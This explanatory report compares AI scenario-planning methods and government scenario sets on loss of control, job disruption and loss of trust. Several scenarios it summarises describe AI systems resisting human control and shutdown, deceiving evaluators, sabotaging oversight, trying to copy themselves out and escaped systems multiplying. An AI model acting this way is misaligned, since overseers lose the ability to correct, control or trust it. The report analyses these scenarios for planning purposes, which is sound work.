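# Loss of control, economic disruption and loss of trust: how AI futures are compared in strategic planning

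## What AI scenarios are and how they are built

An AI scenario is a coherent account of one possible future in which artificial intelligence matters a great deal. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to test their plans. For instance, a health ministry that wants to buy diagnostic software can ask how the purchase would turn out if AI progress stalled, if it sped up, or if the software began to act in ways its operators could not correct. A scenario need not have a probability, but a forecast always has one, stated or implied, because it is a claim about what will happen or when. A possible future becomes a planning case when an organisation commits people, money or procedures to it in advance, however likely or unlikely anyone thinks it is.

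*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found that they largely share a vocabulary, despite a long-standing complaint that the field is confused about the term. There is less agreement about "AGI". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, lists several rival definitions. (Language models drafted most of the report's prose and the researchers checked it.) On an economic definition, AGI can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. On another, it can form and pursue complex goals without people specifying the methods. A system could meet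 the economic definition but have much less autonomy than the other requires, so it might replace office workers without posing much danger of seizing power. That danger grows with autonomy if the system is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

### Why scenario planners avoid probabilities

Scenario planning grew out of American nuclear strategy. According to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), the US Air Force set up RAND after the Second World War in the hope of applying to nuclear war the statistical methods that had worked for battlefield tactics. Using its first model of a nuclear strategy, RAND recommended a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers to overwhelm Soviet air defences. The planes would carry no bombs because the country lacked the fissile material to arm them. Herman Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND,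 concluded that strategists with no past cases to learn from would have to invent some, which he called "ersatz experience". Businesses later adopted the method, most famously Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack led scenario work in the 1970s and, on the usual account, prompted managers to consider an oil shock before one happened.

Scenario writers are reluctant to give odds partly because they face the same problem Kahn did with nuclear war. People normally estimate odds by counting how similar cases turned out, and there is no sample of nuclear wars or of worlds with superintelligence. Scenario writers also want planners to question their picture of how things work, and a planner who sees "5%" beside a story may well stop reading it.

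Decision-makers have never much liked scenarios without probabilities. According to an article in Lawfare, Henry Kissinger wanted "estimates of the relevant betting odds" in 1973. Scoblic and Tetlock cite four futures for China in 2050 that RAND once published. These ranged from triumph to implosion, so it was hard to base a policy on them.

Forecasters complain that stories mislead because detail makes them more convincing without making them more likely. The probability of two events A and B both happening can't exceed the probability of A alone, so adding a detail can't raise the probability of the whole story. Suppose a story about an AI takeover has five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, even though a reader may find every step plausible. But a low probability for one route to a takeover doesn't imply a low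 probability of takeover overall, since other routes may lead there.

Forecasting also has limits, both in how far ahead it can look and in which questions it can answer. In a tournament set up by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's best volunteers scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that for events three to five years away, even the best forecasters drift towards random guessing. As of late 2026, a scenario set in 2030 falls within that range. Forecasters also need questions that a clairvoyant could answer without asking what the questioner meant. "Will people lose control of AI?" fails this test. "Will any developer report before 2028 that a model copied itself to an outside server without permission?" comes much closer to passing, but it is a much narrower question.

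Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature asserts that scenario planning works but rarely offers robust evidence. The European Environment Agency, which reviewed 52 evaluations, also reported a shortage of research on how scenarios affect policy.

### Three families of future

The futures that AI planners worry about fall roughly into three families, according to where the main harm comes from.

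Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For example, a shop owner might tell an AI agent to stop ordering stock, then find the next morning that it has kept buying through an account it opened without her knowledge. Loss of control can last an hour or forever, and researchers have begun to grade it by severity. The extreme form is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people against their will.

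In an economic scenario, AI causes harm through its effects on jobs, wages, markets or the concentration of wealth. For example, an accountancy firm that used to hire twelve trainees a year hires two, because software now does the bookkeeping.

In a trust scenario, people stop trusting information, institutions or AI itself. For example, a man's grandson calls to ask for money, and the man hangs up because he can't tell whether the voice is real.

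The families overlap because they share causes. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its 2025 scenario set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, with 25 factors that might shape AI's course. One was job loss, defined as a rise in US unemployment of at least five percentage points because of AI. According to the method notes, the team dropped it from the core list because it depends largely on how autonomous AI systems become. Autonomy also makes a system hard to stop, so the same advance can contribute to both economic disruption and loss of control. Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as people hand work and decisions to AI, belongs about equally to both families. Scenarios from all three families could occur in the same decade, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

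AI scenarios differ in how much warning they are likely to give. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely deployed; and when it has measurable effects on society. Mass unemployment requires all three, and labour ministries can see it developing in the statistics, but a dangerous system might escape its developer at the first stage, before wide deployment.

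### Four ways to build a scenario

The classic technique starts from critical uncertainties, factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose direction nobody knows. A planner takes two of them, pushes each to its extremes and describes the four worlds that result. With capability and control as the factors, the grid might look like this:

| | Control high | Control low |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability high** | AI does most office work and people can still correct it. The quarrel is over jobs and who owns the gains. | Very able systems pursue goals nobody chose. Takeover becomes possible. |
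| **Capability low** | AI is a handy tool and working life changes slowly. | Clumsy agents leak data and send payments to the wrong people. Customers give up on them. |

The planner then works backwards from each box to identify what would have had to happen to produce it. The grid is easy to understand, but it obviously misses some cases. The fake grandson scam doesn't clearly belong in any box, since a fraudster may have full control of his tools. A third factor would help, but every yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations.

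Scenario teams usually use morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of factors and discarding the incoherent ones. CFG cut its 25 factors to nine, including whether AI agents can at least triple the speed of AI research, and whether anyone knows a robust way to keep AI systems on their developers' goals once people can no longer judge the systems' work. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team first ruled out incoherent pairs and triplets of answers, since excluding a single pair removes 128 combinations. They then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines and revised them after comments from 20 outside experts. They considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a similar approach for *AI Scenarios 2030*, going from six critical uncertainties to five narratives.

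This process involves more judgement than it appears to. CFG left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it thought such worlds were unlikely. It also left out combinations with neither automated AI research nor a robust method of alignment, reasoning that misalignment matters less when systems are less capable. That reasoning is defensible, but the exclusion steers the set's loss-of-control scenarios towards worlds of fast progress before anyone starts writing the narratives.

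A second technique is the dated narrative forecast, which follows a single timeline month by month or year by year. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a story that includes an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had tried the form in 2021 with *What 2026 Looks Like*. Dates make the writer commit to a causal chain that readers can later check, but each added detail makes the forecast as a whole less likely to be correct.

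Planners can also survey people, asking how likely and how damaging each event on a list would be, and then rank the events by the answers. The ranking is sensitive to which events are listed, and the answers to how the questions are worded. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, was 2116.

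Finally, planners can run an exercise in which they put people in a situation and ask what they would do. RAND ran a series of these called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the US government's normal processes. Such exercises give rather good evidence about which beliefs drive the people who would have to respond, though only weak evidence about what AI will do.

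### Four meanings of "weight"

The claim that a government "gives weight" to AI takeover could mean any of four things, and people who argue about AI planning often switch between these meanings.

The plainest way to give weight to a future is to state a probability, such as 10%, though later events may show that the forecaster was badly calibrated. A survey rank is weaker, because it only places a future above or below others on the same list, and even the top item could be improbable. Similarly, a respondent who says that 2030 will "most resemble" some story is not giving odds that the story will come true. Inclusion in a published set is an even weaker guide to likelihood. One takeover story among five does not mean a 20% chance of takeover, and CFG's set omits harmless open models even though its authors find that future plausible. Finally, an organisation can give weight to a future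 by committing resources such as staff, budgets, drills and legal powers.

Planners can, and often should, commit far more resources to a scenario than its probability alone would suggest. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and a measure would prevent a share r of the expected loss. On a simple expected-cost calculation, the measure is worth buying if it costs less than p × r × L. For example, if there is a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss, a measure that prevents a tenth of the expected loss is worth up to $100 million.

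A large enough L will justify almost anything, and human extinction is about as large as L gets. Scoblic and Tetlock warn that a United States that prepared for every imaginable threat could do little else. So the dispute over planning for takeover is partly about p, but a good deal of it is about r, or whether anyone knows a measure that would help. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that figure.

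### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining the benefits of scenarios and forecasting through "question clusters". Analysts write scenarios, identify near-term events that would suggest the world is heading towards one of them, and ask skilled forecasters for the odds of each event. For the "Triumphant China" future, their sample questions included whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023 and whether China would take control of a particular island in the South China Sea. Any one answer is weak evidence, but if the whole cluster moves towards the same future, planners have a reason to adjust their plans early.

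*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes Foretell, a pilot at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students. The team wrote three scenarios for 2025 from a two-by-two grid of US-China tension and how well the AI industry does. They broke the scenarios into measurable trends and compared the crowd's forecast for each measure with a projection from past data. They scored each measure by dividing the gap between the forecast and the projection by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For example, the crowd expected US-China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the projection, and the interval was $156 billion wide, so the score was 0.9.

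Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely, but their table shows that they relied largely on judgement rather than on the scores. The biggest surprise by far, a score of 5.2 for remote software jobs, pointed to "Virtually Integrated", the scenario with low tension and a booming AI industry, which they placed last. A plain average of the five trends would have put that scenario first, at about 0.9, against 0.3 for "Tense Economic-Security Balance" and a negative score for "Domestic & Securitized". Page and colleagues declined to average at that level, probably wisely, because doing so with so few measures would magnify errors.

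*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, sets out a procedure for combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners break scenarios into drivers and signals, choose the forecasting questions whose answers would most change a decision, use the forecasts to update the scenarios, and brief policymakers regularly. Sarma and colleagues also want to combine the two methods. They suggest that planners revisit any assumption of slow progress once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects alone, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

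These are proposals and a proof of concept. None of them compares planners who used question clusters with planners who used scenarios alone, so it is still unclear whether the combination leads to better decisions. Officials may also ignore the forecasts. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two government forecasting efforts, which found that the results were essentially ignored in the policy process. Foretell passed to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, whose forecasting initiative also produced the paper with Metaculus. RAND has closed the programme and keeps the site as a read-only archive.

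## The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030. It wrote the first quickly in 2023 to inform the AI safety summit Britain held that November, but did not publish it until April 2025. It published the second in June 2026 after working with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. GO-Science reports that departments have used the first set widely, and it wants them to use the second as a common baseline for long-term planning. If they do, the choices made in writing the scenarios will affect which AI risks British officials plan for.

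### From 32 combinations to five

The first set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), drew on more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five: how capable the best systems become, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. It then described two plausible but extreme outcomes for each. For capability, one outcome is AI that responds to requests under human supervision and doesn't improve itself, and the other is an early form of AGI that sets its own goals and acts without human input, including in the physical world.

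Five factors with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left a shortlist of 13. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight combinations, because the other three factors can still vary. If the team ruled out only pairs, it needed at least three of them to remove 19 combinations. Experts then voted on the shortlist, which helped the team settle on five that seemed diverse and interesting enough.

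The elimination stage involved rough judgements of plausibility, but the vote did not. An expert voting for variety has good reason to skip a likely combination that resembles one already on the list.

The team scored each finished story from 1 (low) to 5 (high). On access, 1 means a few large companies control the systems, and 5 means the systems are open to almost anyone.

| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Closest 2026 scenario |
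|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off (merged) |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

Two of the scenarios involve systems that people may not be able to control. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine several narrow systems into highly autonomous agents and release them. The agents pursue their users' goals with little regard for side effects, and some pirate software or hijack other people's computing power. Some users also deploy the agents for deliberate attacks.

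Knife's Edge is closer to the classic fear of losing control of AI. A big company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the system passes the agreed checks. The evaluators can't tell whether it is behaving well or has just recognised that it is being tested. Some researchers worry that it could bypass its safeguards and improve its own code. The scenario ends with a catastrophe possible but uncertain. According to GO-Science, some of the experts thought such outcomes implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario plausible enough to plan for.

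The team deliberately left out any largely favourable future. Most of the experts believed that reaching one would take new policies, and the scenarios had to exclude new British policies so that officials could test their own ideas against each scenario.

### What the public made of the first set

Thinks, a research company, discussed the five stories with 32 members of the public in three locations. Each person attended two workshops. The participants put safety ahead of capability and breadth of use. They feared mass unemployment, an unfair division of the gains, more sophisticated crime, and the loss of skills and social ties. They regarded job losses as inevitable but disagreed about which jobs AI could or should replace. They found the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen.

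The 32 workshop participants were too few to represent the country, and the scenarios they read were deliberately gloomy. GO-Science accepts that this gloom probably made the risks easier to picture than the benefits, although participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any of the scenarios. The organisers also expanded the "constraints" on AI to include laws and regulation, which the original scenarios leave out. Participants who called for high constraints were therefore partly asking for government action that was missing from the scenarios.

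### What changed in 2026

The 2026 team kept the original uncertainties with modest changes. It separated labour displacement from adoption and made it a sixth factor, so the spread of AI and its effect on jobs are now scored separately. It also moved shortages of data and computing power from access to capability, and renamed safety "security". Six factors would give 64 combinations with two outcomes each, and give 15,625 when scored from 1 to 5. GO-Science describes no new round of elimination or voting, however, and the team seems mostly to have revised the original scenarios.

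| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the story headings and sometimes differ from those elsewhere in the document. For example, an annex on the changes since 2023 gives Slow Burn a 2 for access. The scale is relative, so a capability score of 1 still means systems that are substantially better than those of 2026, write nearly all code and match a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks.

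That annex explains most of the revisions. Slow Burn replaced AI Disappoints because the team now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if its highest capabilities take longer to arrive. For Open Frontier, the team cut the Wild West's capability score from 3 to 1 and gave more space to the opportunities from open models. For Transformation Economy, it raised adoption from 3 to 5, since mass job loss would require a great many firms to adopt AI. Augmented Growth is new and adds the positive outcomes that the first set lacked. In this scenario, workers direct teams of AI agents, real wages grow and overall unemployment stays stable.

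The most important change for loss of control is the merger that produced Take-Off. The 2023 set had two worlds with a capability score of 5, one with a safety score of 4 and the other with a safety score of 1. The 2026 set has only one, with a security score of 1. The team also resolved the uncertainty in Knife's Edge, where the evaluators suspected in 2023 that the system might be deceiving them. In 2026 the narrator confirms that it is.

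The merger also removed the only scenario in which anyone can get the most capable systems. In the 2026 set, access is wide only when the capability score is 1. The team reasons that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up when frontier progress slows. But it also notes that the gap has narrowed even during rapid progress, and that an open model now matches a closed one after about three months. A world with very capable open models seems too plausible to drop, especially since the 2023 participants found that scenario so believable.

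GO-Science groups the five futures by whether AI progress slows (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues on trend (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) or takes off. It is less clear about which trend it means. The introduction cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time. That length rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three months, but an annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

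In the two "continued" futures, AI can complete tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer. A working month is about 170 hours, slightly less than four doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that length in the first half of 2028 if it doubles every seven months, or early in 2027 if it doubles every three. The real date could be much later, because METR's tasks are tidier than most office work and its measure requires AI to succeed only half the time, which is too unreliable for a job. Still, on these figures, progress could slow considerably and AI could still complete month-long tasks by 2030.

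### Take-Off beside Transformation Economy

In Take-Off, AI automates AI research, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. An American public-private partnership controls the best of them, with China close behind. During training, the leading system acquired the unintended goals of resisting human control and gaining influence. Its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in a race, and they give it control of critical systems. It quietly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy, and a leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each fix seems to work, and the system's reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check.

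This is loss of control but not yet a takeover, because in 2030 people still formally approve the big decisions, though they mostly rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand. GO-Science suggests only in an outlook to 2040 that AI systems might use cyberattacks or dangerous science, or persuade powerful people, to keep or extend their power. It describes the most extreme outcome as an existential threat.

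In Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and generally does what its operators want. Criminals and hostile states still misuse it, but the main harm comes through the labour market. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Because two American companies dominate the market, much of the profit leaves Britain, while tax revenue falls and welfare spending rises.

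Take-Off, the scenario about loss of control, also has worse unemployment than Transformation Economy, scoring 5 for displacement against 4. Their accounts of the labour market share whole passages, including the estimate that half of those displaced find new jobs, but the scenarios differ on growth. In Transformation Economy, people without wages spend less, which cancels almost all the growth Britain would have gained from AI. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing quickly despite mass unemployment. Formal models of job loss could test both assumptions, and GO-Science says that further modelling is under way.

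Transformation Economy also involves some loss of control. Managers keep the final say over strategy but override AI less and less, which is gradual disempowerment even though the software mostly works as intended. The outlook to 2040 adds that fully automating AI research could suddenly produce systems far more capable than human experts, and that people might then struggle to keep those systems aligned. Transformation Economy could therefore turn into Take-Off a few years after 2030. A labour ministry that prepares for mass unemployment would be preparing for part of both scenarios, but its retraining schemes would not help control a system that resists shutdown.

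Better security can also increase job losses, because organisations give more access and autonomy to AI systems they consider secure, and those systems need fewer human supervisors. This happens in the Transformation Economy scenario. In Take-Off, deception has the same effect, because it leads employers and governments to trust an untrustworthy system.

Loss of control also occurs in Open Frontier, where AI progress has slowed and systems are far less capable. Operators occasionally lose control of a system through misalignment, sabotage or a chain of failures among several agents. Some escaped systems have coordinated huge numbers of copies, accumulated resources, evaded shutdown and become more capable over time. This behaviour is much the same as in stories about AI takeover, but although the damage includes service outages, society continues to function.

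### How the design favours some futures

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope, but some of its findings bear on it. In its key findings, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which counts against Open Frontier. It also concludes from its evidence review that AI will probably reach human-level ability in risky fields such as hacking before there are robust methods of alignment. That counts against Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which combine roughly human-level AI with security scores of 5 and 4, though in Augmented Growth this is explained by dangerous incidents that frighten developers and governments into making progress on safety. An official could piece together a rough ranking from such remarks, but would have to look for them in the annexes.

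Because the scenarios exclude British policy, they are useful for testing policies but poor as forecasts. The 2023 team conceded that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing until 2030. Any probability attached to Take-Off as written would therefore be conditional on a passive Britain. This condition matters more in some scenarios than in others. British employment law and welfare policy could do a lot to soften Transformation Economy, whereas Take-Off depends largely on decisions in Washington, Beijing and a few American companies. The exclusion is also not complete in Augmented Growth, where the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, agree on shared safety standards.

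The scenarios cover labour displacement much better now that it is a separate factor. Separating it made sense because a country can adopt AI widely without replacing many workers. All five scenarios describe who loses work, who finds it again and at what wage, so each contains something an economic ministry can use.

The same reasoning applies to security, but the team did not split that factor. A single score covers both whether AI stays under control and whether malicious people can exploit it, and those can move in opposite directions. In Take-Off, the leading systems resist attempts to trick them into misbehaving, yet they are thoroughly misaligned. In Open Frontier, developers have made progress on getting open models to act as intended, but anyone can strip out the safeguards. The scores of 1 and 2 make the two scenarios look similar, and would be little help to a department deciding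 whether to spend money on policing or on the ability to shut systems down.

Trust has no score of its own either. The adoption factor includes whether the public trusts AI, and GO-Science acknowledges that trust could be one of the most important influences on how far adoption goes. Trust in information comes up mainly under security. The starkest example is in Slow Burn, the calmest of the five futures, where fake media routinely creates false accounts of major events and hostile states send AI agents to argue with voters online before elections. This erodes trust in the democratic process, yet Slow Burn still scores 4 for security because defences against cyberattacks generally keep up. The 2023 Wild West scenario came closer to focusing on loss of trust, with voice cloning, mass fraud, and schools struggling to teach children who were confused about what a fact is. Much of that disappeared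 when Wild West became Open Frontier, so no 2026 scenario has the collapse of trust as its main harm.

The scenarios pair full misalignment only with the highest capability, and this choice affects planning for takeover more than any other. Safety measures do tend to lag behind capability, and CFG defended a similar exclusion in its own set. But systems could plausibly acquire hidden goals well before they outperform every expert, and an official who thinks Take-Off's technology is far-fetched can dismiss hidden goals along with it. The highest capability also never occurs with good security, so an official can't use the set to ask what very powerful and obedient AI would do to Britain, a possibility that Knife's Edge left open in 2023.

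A case study included with the 2026 scenarios shows how their design can affect planning. In it, the Department of Health and Social Care treated high AI capability as given and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable for a health service deciding how to deploy advanced AI, but it meant dropping Open Frontier, the only scenario in which less capable systems go rogue. The department also redefined security as whether governance can manage risk without making the country less competitive. In the original scenarios, the first question under that heading was whether AI will remain controllable.

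Planners can partly fix this. GO-Science recommends testing plans against shocks as well as scenarios, and one of its example shocks is the failure of safety checks agreed between government and the leading companies. A hospital planner could add that shock to Augmented Growth and ask what would happen if the diagnostic software everyone relied on turned out to have deceived its evaluators. This would test the plan against misalignment without assuming superhuman AI by 2029. But planners would have to think of the test themselves, whereas Take-Off is already written for them.

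### The OECD and the Centre for Future Generations

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four trajectories for AI capability up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The stalled trajectory is a useful addition, because even the lowest score in the British scenarios represents substantial improvement. Because the OECD trajectories cover only capability, they also avoid tying fast progress to disaster. But planners have to work out what each trajectory would mean for jobs, trust or control, and two ministries could easily draw opposite conclusions from the same one.

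Like the British scenarios, the five from the Centre for Future Generations are full narratives, but the set has alternative endings, one of which is loss of control. Planners can therefore hold the technology and politics steady and ask which decisions or discoveries lead to one ending rather than another. A government would need to know this before paying for a safeguard. Take-Off has no alternative ending, so it shows how people lose control of the leading system but not what would have had to go differently for them to keep it.

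## Canada's ranking of disruptions: when people cannot tell what is true

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), by the Canadian government's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, describes 35 possible disruptions. Around 500 people inside and outside government rated them, and "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" came first for likelihood and impact combined. None of the 2026 British scenarios has such a collapse of trust as its main harm. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" came sixth, though its description has little to do with AI escaping human control.

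### How the survey ranked 35 disruptions

The team drew its list from a literature review, interviews with experts, conversations with policymakers and workshops. Respondents scored the likelihood and impact of each disruption from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and estimated how many years away it was. Every disruption averaged more than 2 on both scales. Policy Horizons published the ranks and the expected years, but showed the averages only on a chart.

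| Combined rank | Disruption | Years away (from 2024) | Likelihood rank | Impact rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | Below 10 |
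| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Below 10 |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 | Below 10 | 10 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 | 6 | Below 10 |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 | Below 10 | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 | Below 10 | 9 |

Biodiversity loss ranked second for both likelihood and impact, but overall it still placed below people being unable to tell what is true, which ranked only eighth for impact. That disruption must therefore have had a large lead on likelihood. The Energy Mix, a climate news site, read the chart as placing only biodiversity loss high on both scales.

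The wording may partly explain that lead. People can be more or less able to tell what is true, and in 2024 they were already struggling, whereas a world war either breaks out or doesn't. A separate Policy Horizons Canada brief (2024) on deepfakes (fabricated or altered images, video or sound) mentioned a fake picture of the Pope in a puffy coat. A respondent who remembered that picture could reasonably have given the disruption a 5. On average, respondents expected the disruption by about 2027, but Policy Horizons set no threshold for it, so nobody will be able to say that year whether they were right.

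Policy Horizons also asked which disruptions would make others more likely. It found six closely linked ones, including the truth disruption and "runs wild", and concluded that the links make each of them more probable. That follows only if respondents ignored the links when they first scored likelihood. For example, if two disruptions each have a 30% chance, the chance of both is 9% if they are independent and 30% if they always occur together, but the chance of each one is still 30%. The risk of several disruptions at once is still a good reason to plan for them together.

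### What "runs wild" means

Policy Horizons describes a future in which AI develops quickly and spreads everywhere, society can't keep up, and most people don't know where or how others are using it. Competition could tempt developers to cut corners, and regulators could fall behind. Policy Horizons also mentions bias, lost privacy, manipulative content and the strain on energy and water supplies. Although the heading suggests a machine that nobody can stop, the closest the description comes to loss of control is a remark that AI could exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and Policy Horizons doesn't say whether people would be directing the attacks.

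"Runs wild" means AI outpacing society's rules, and none of the 35 disruptions is an AI takeover. The rankings fit this reading, since "runs wild" made the top ten for likelihood but not for impact. If respondents had pictured a takeover, they would presumably have rated its impact near the top, as they did for world war, which ranked first for impact but outside the top ten for likelihood.

The survey never asked about an AI takeover, so it would be wrong to conclude from the headings that Canadian experts rank one sixth and expect it by 2030, or that they consider it less serious than confusion about what is true. The sixth-place ranking supports faster regulation and more transparency, but has little bearing on whether to prepare for systems that resist shutdown. A heading such as "AI outpaces the rules" would have made this obvious. A different heading might also have changed the scores,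 which Policy Horizons could have tested by showing half the respondents a plainer one.

The entries also overlap. The description of "runs wild" includes a flood of undetectable AI-made content and threats to essential services, which the truth and cyberattack disruptions already cover. A respondent worried mainly about fake videos might therefore have given high scores to two entries. A survey comparing trust with loss of control would need to separate them, for example by asking about fabricated evidence in one entry and AI systems that people can't shut down in another.

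Policy Horizons noted that people sometimes judge a high-impact disruption improbable because it is hard to imagine, so it picked out eight disruptions that it thought survey respondents had underrated. These include a world war and a civil war in the United States, but none concerns AI. The same reasoning would have supported adding an AI takeover.

### How trust in information could collapse

A collapse of trust in information would probably begin with cheaper fakes. Deepfakes have become easier and cheaper to make over the past five years, and more convincing, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, an annual survey and analysis by the organisation that hosts the Davos meetings. States, trolls, fraudsters and unscrupulous PR firms can therefore produce more of them.

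People then find it harder to sort real material from fake. The Forum cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 58% of respondents worldwide, and 73% in the United States, worried about telling true from false in online news. But the survey measured worry, and people who worry about fakes may still be good at spotting them.

People then begin to doubt genuine material too, which can happen even if no fake has fooled anyone. Suppose genuine recordings of politicians outnumber fakes by 99 to 1 and viewers can't tell them apart. A sensible viewer should still give any one recording a 99% chance of being genuine. If fakes become as common as genuine recordings, that chance falls to 50%, and a minister filmed taking a bribe can call the film a fake with some hope of being believed.

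When people cannot tell what is true, they fall back on sources they already trust, which differ from group to group. Policy Horizons expects more people to live in "separate realities" and public bodies to struggle to get their messages across. For example, a town might receive a wildfire evacuation order by text message a week after two fake ones. Some families might wait for a neighbour to confirm the order, and the road could close before they leave. In an election, the losing side could dispute the evidence as well as the result.

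The later steps are less certain than the earlier ones. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), a set of ten insights about the technology's future, describes a future in which distrust is the normal attitude online, but people may also rely on a few trusted sources and use new ways of proving who sent a message. If the town's residents can verify the evacuation order, they will leave in time, even if they saw many fake videos that month. So it matters a great deal whether governments build trustworthy channels before they need them.

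### Evidence from persuasion experiments

The best recent evidence is on a related question, whether AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes in these ratings with those of people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

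Members of the public shifted other people's opinions by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the issues and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. AI limited to roughly human speed and length only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share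 of the persuader's claims that were false.

This last result supports the heading of Canada's top disruption almost word for word, at least for claims that come up in conversation. It fits the rest of the trust scenario less well, because participants changed their minds by accepting what a stranger told them, which shows too much trust rather than too little. The experiments also tested persuasion on ordinary policy questions, not the effect of fake videos or invented news.

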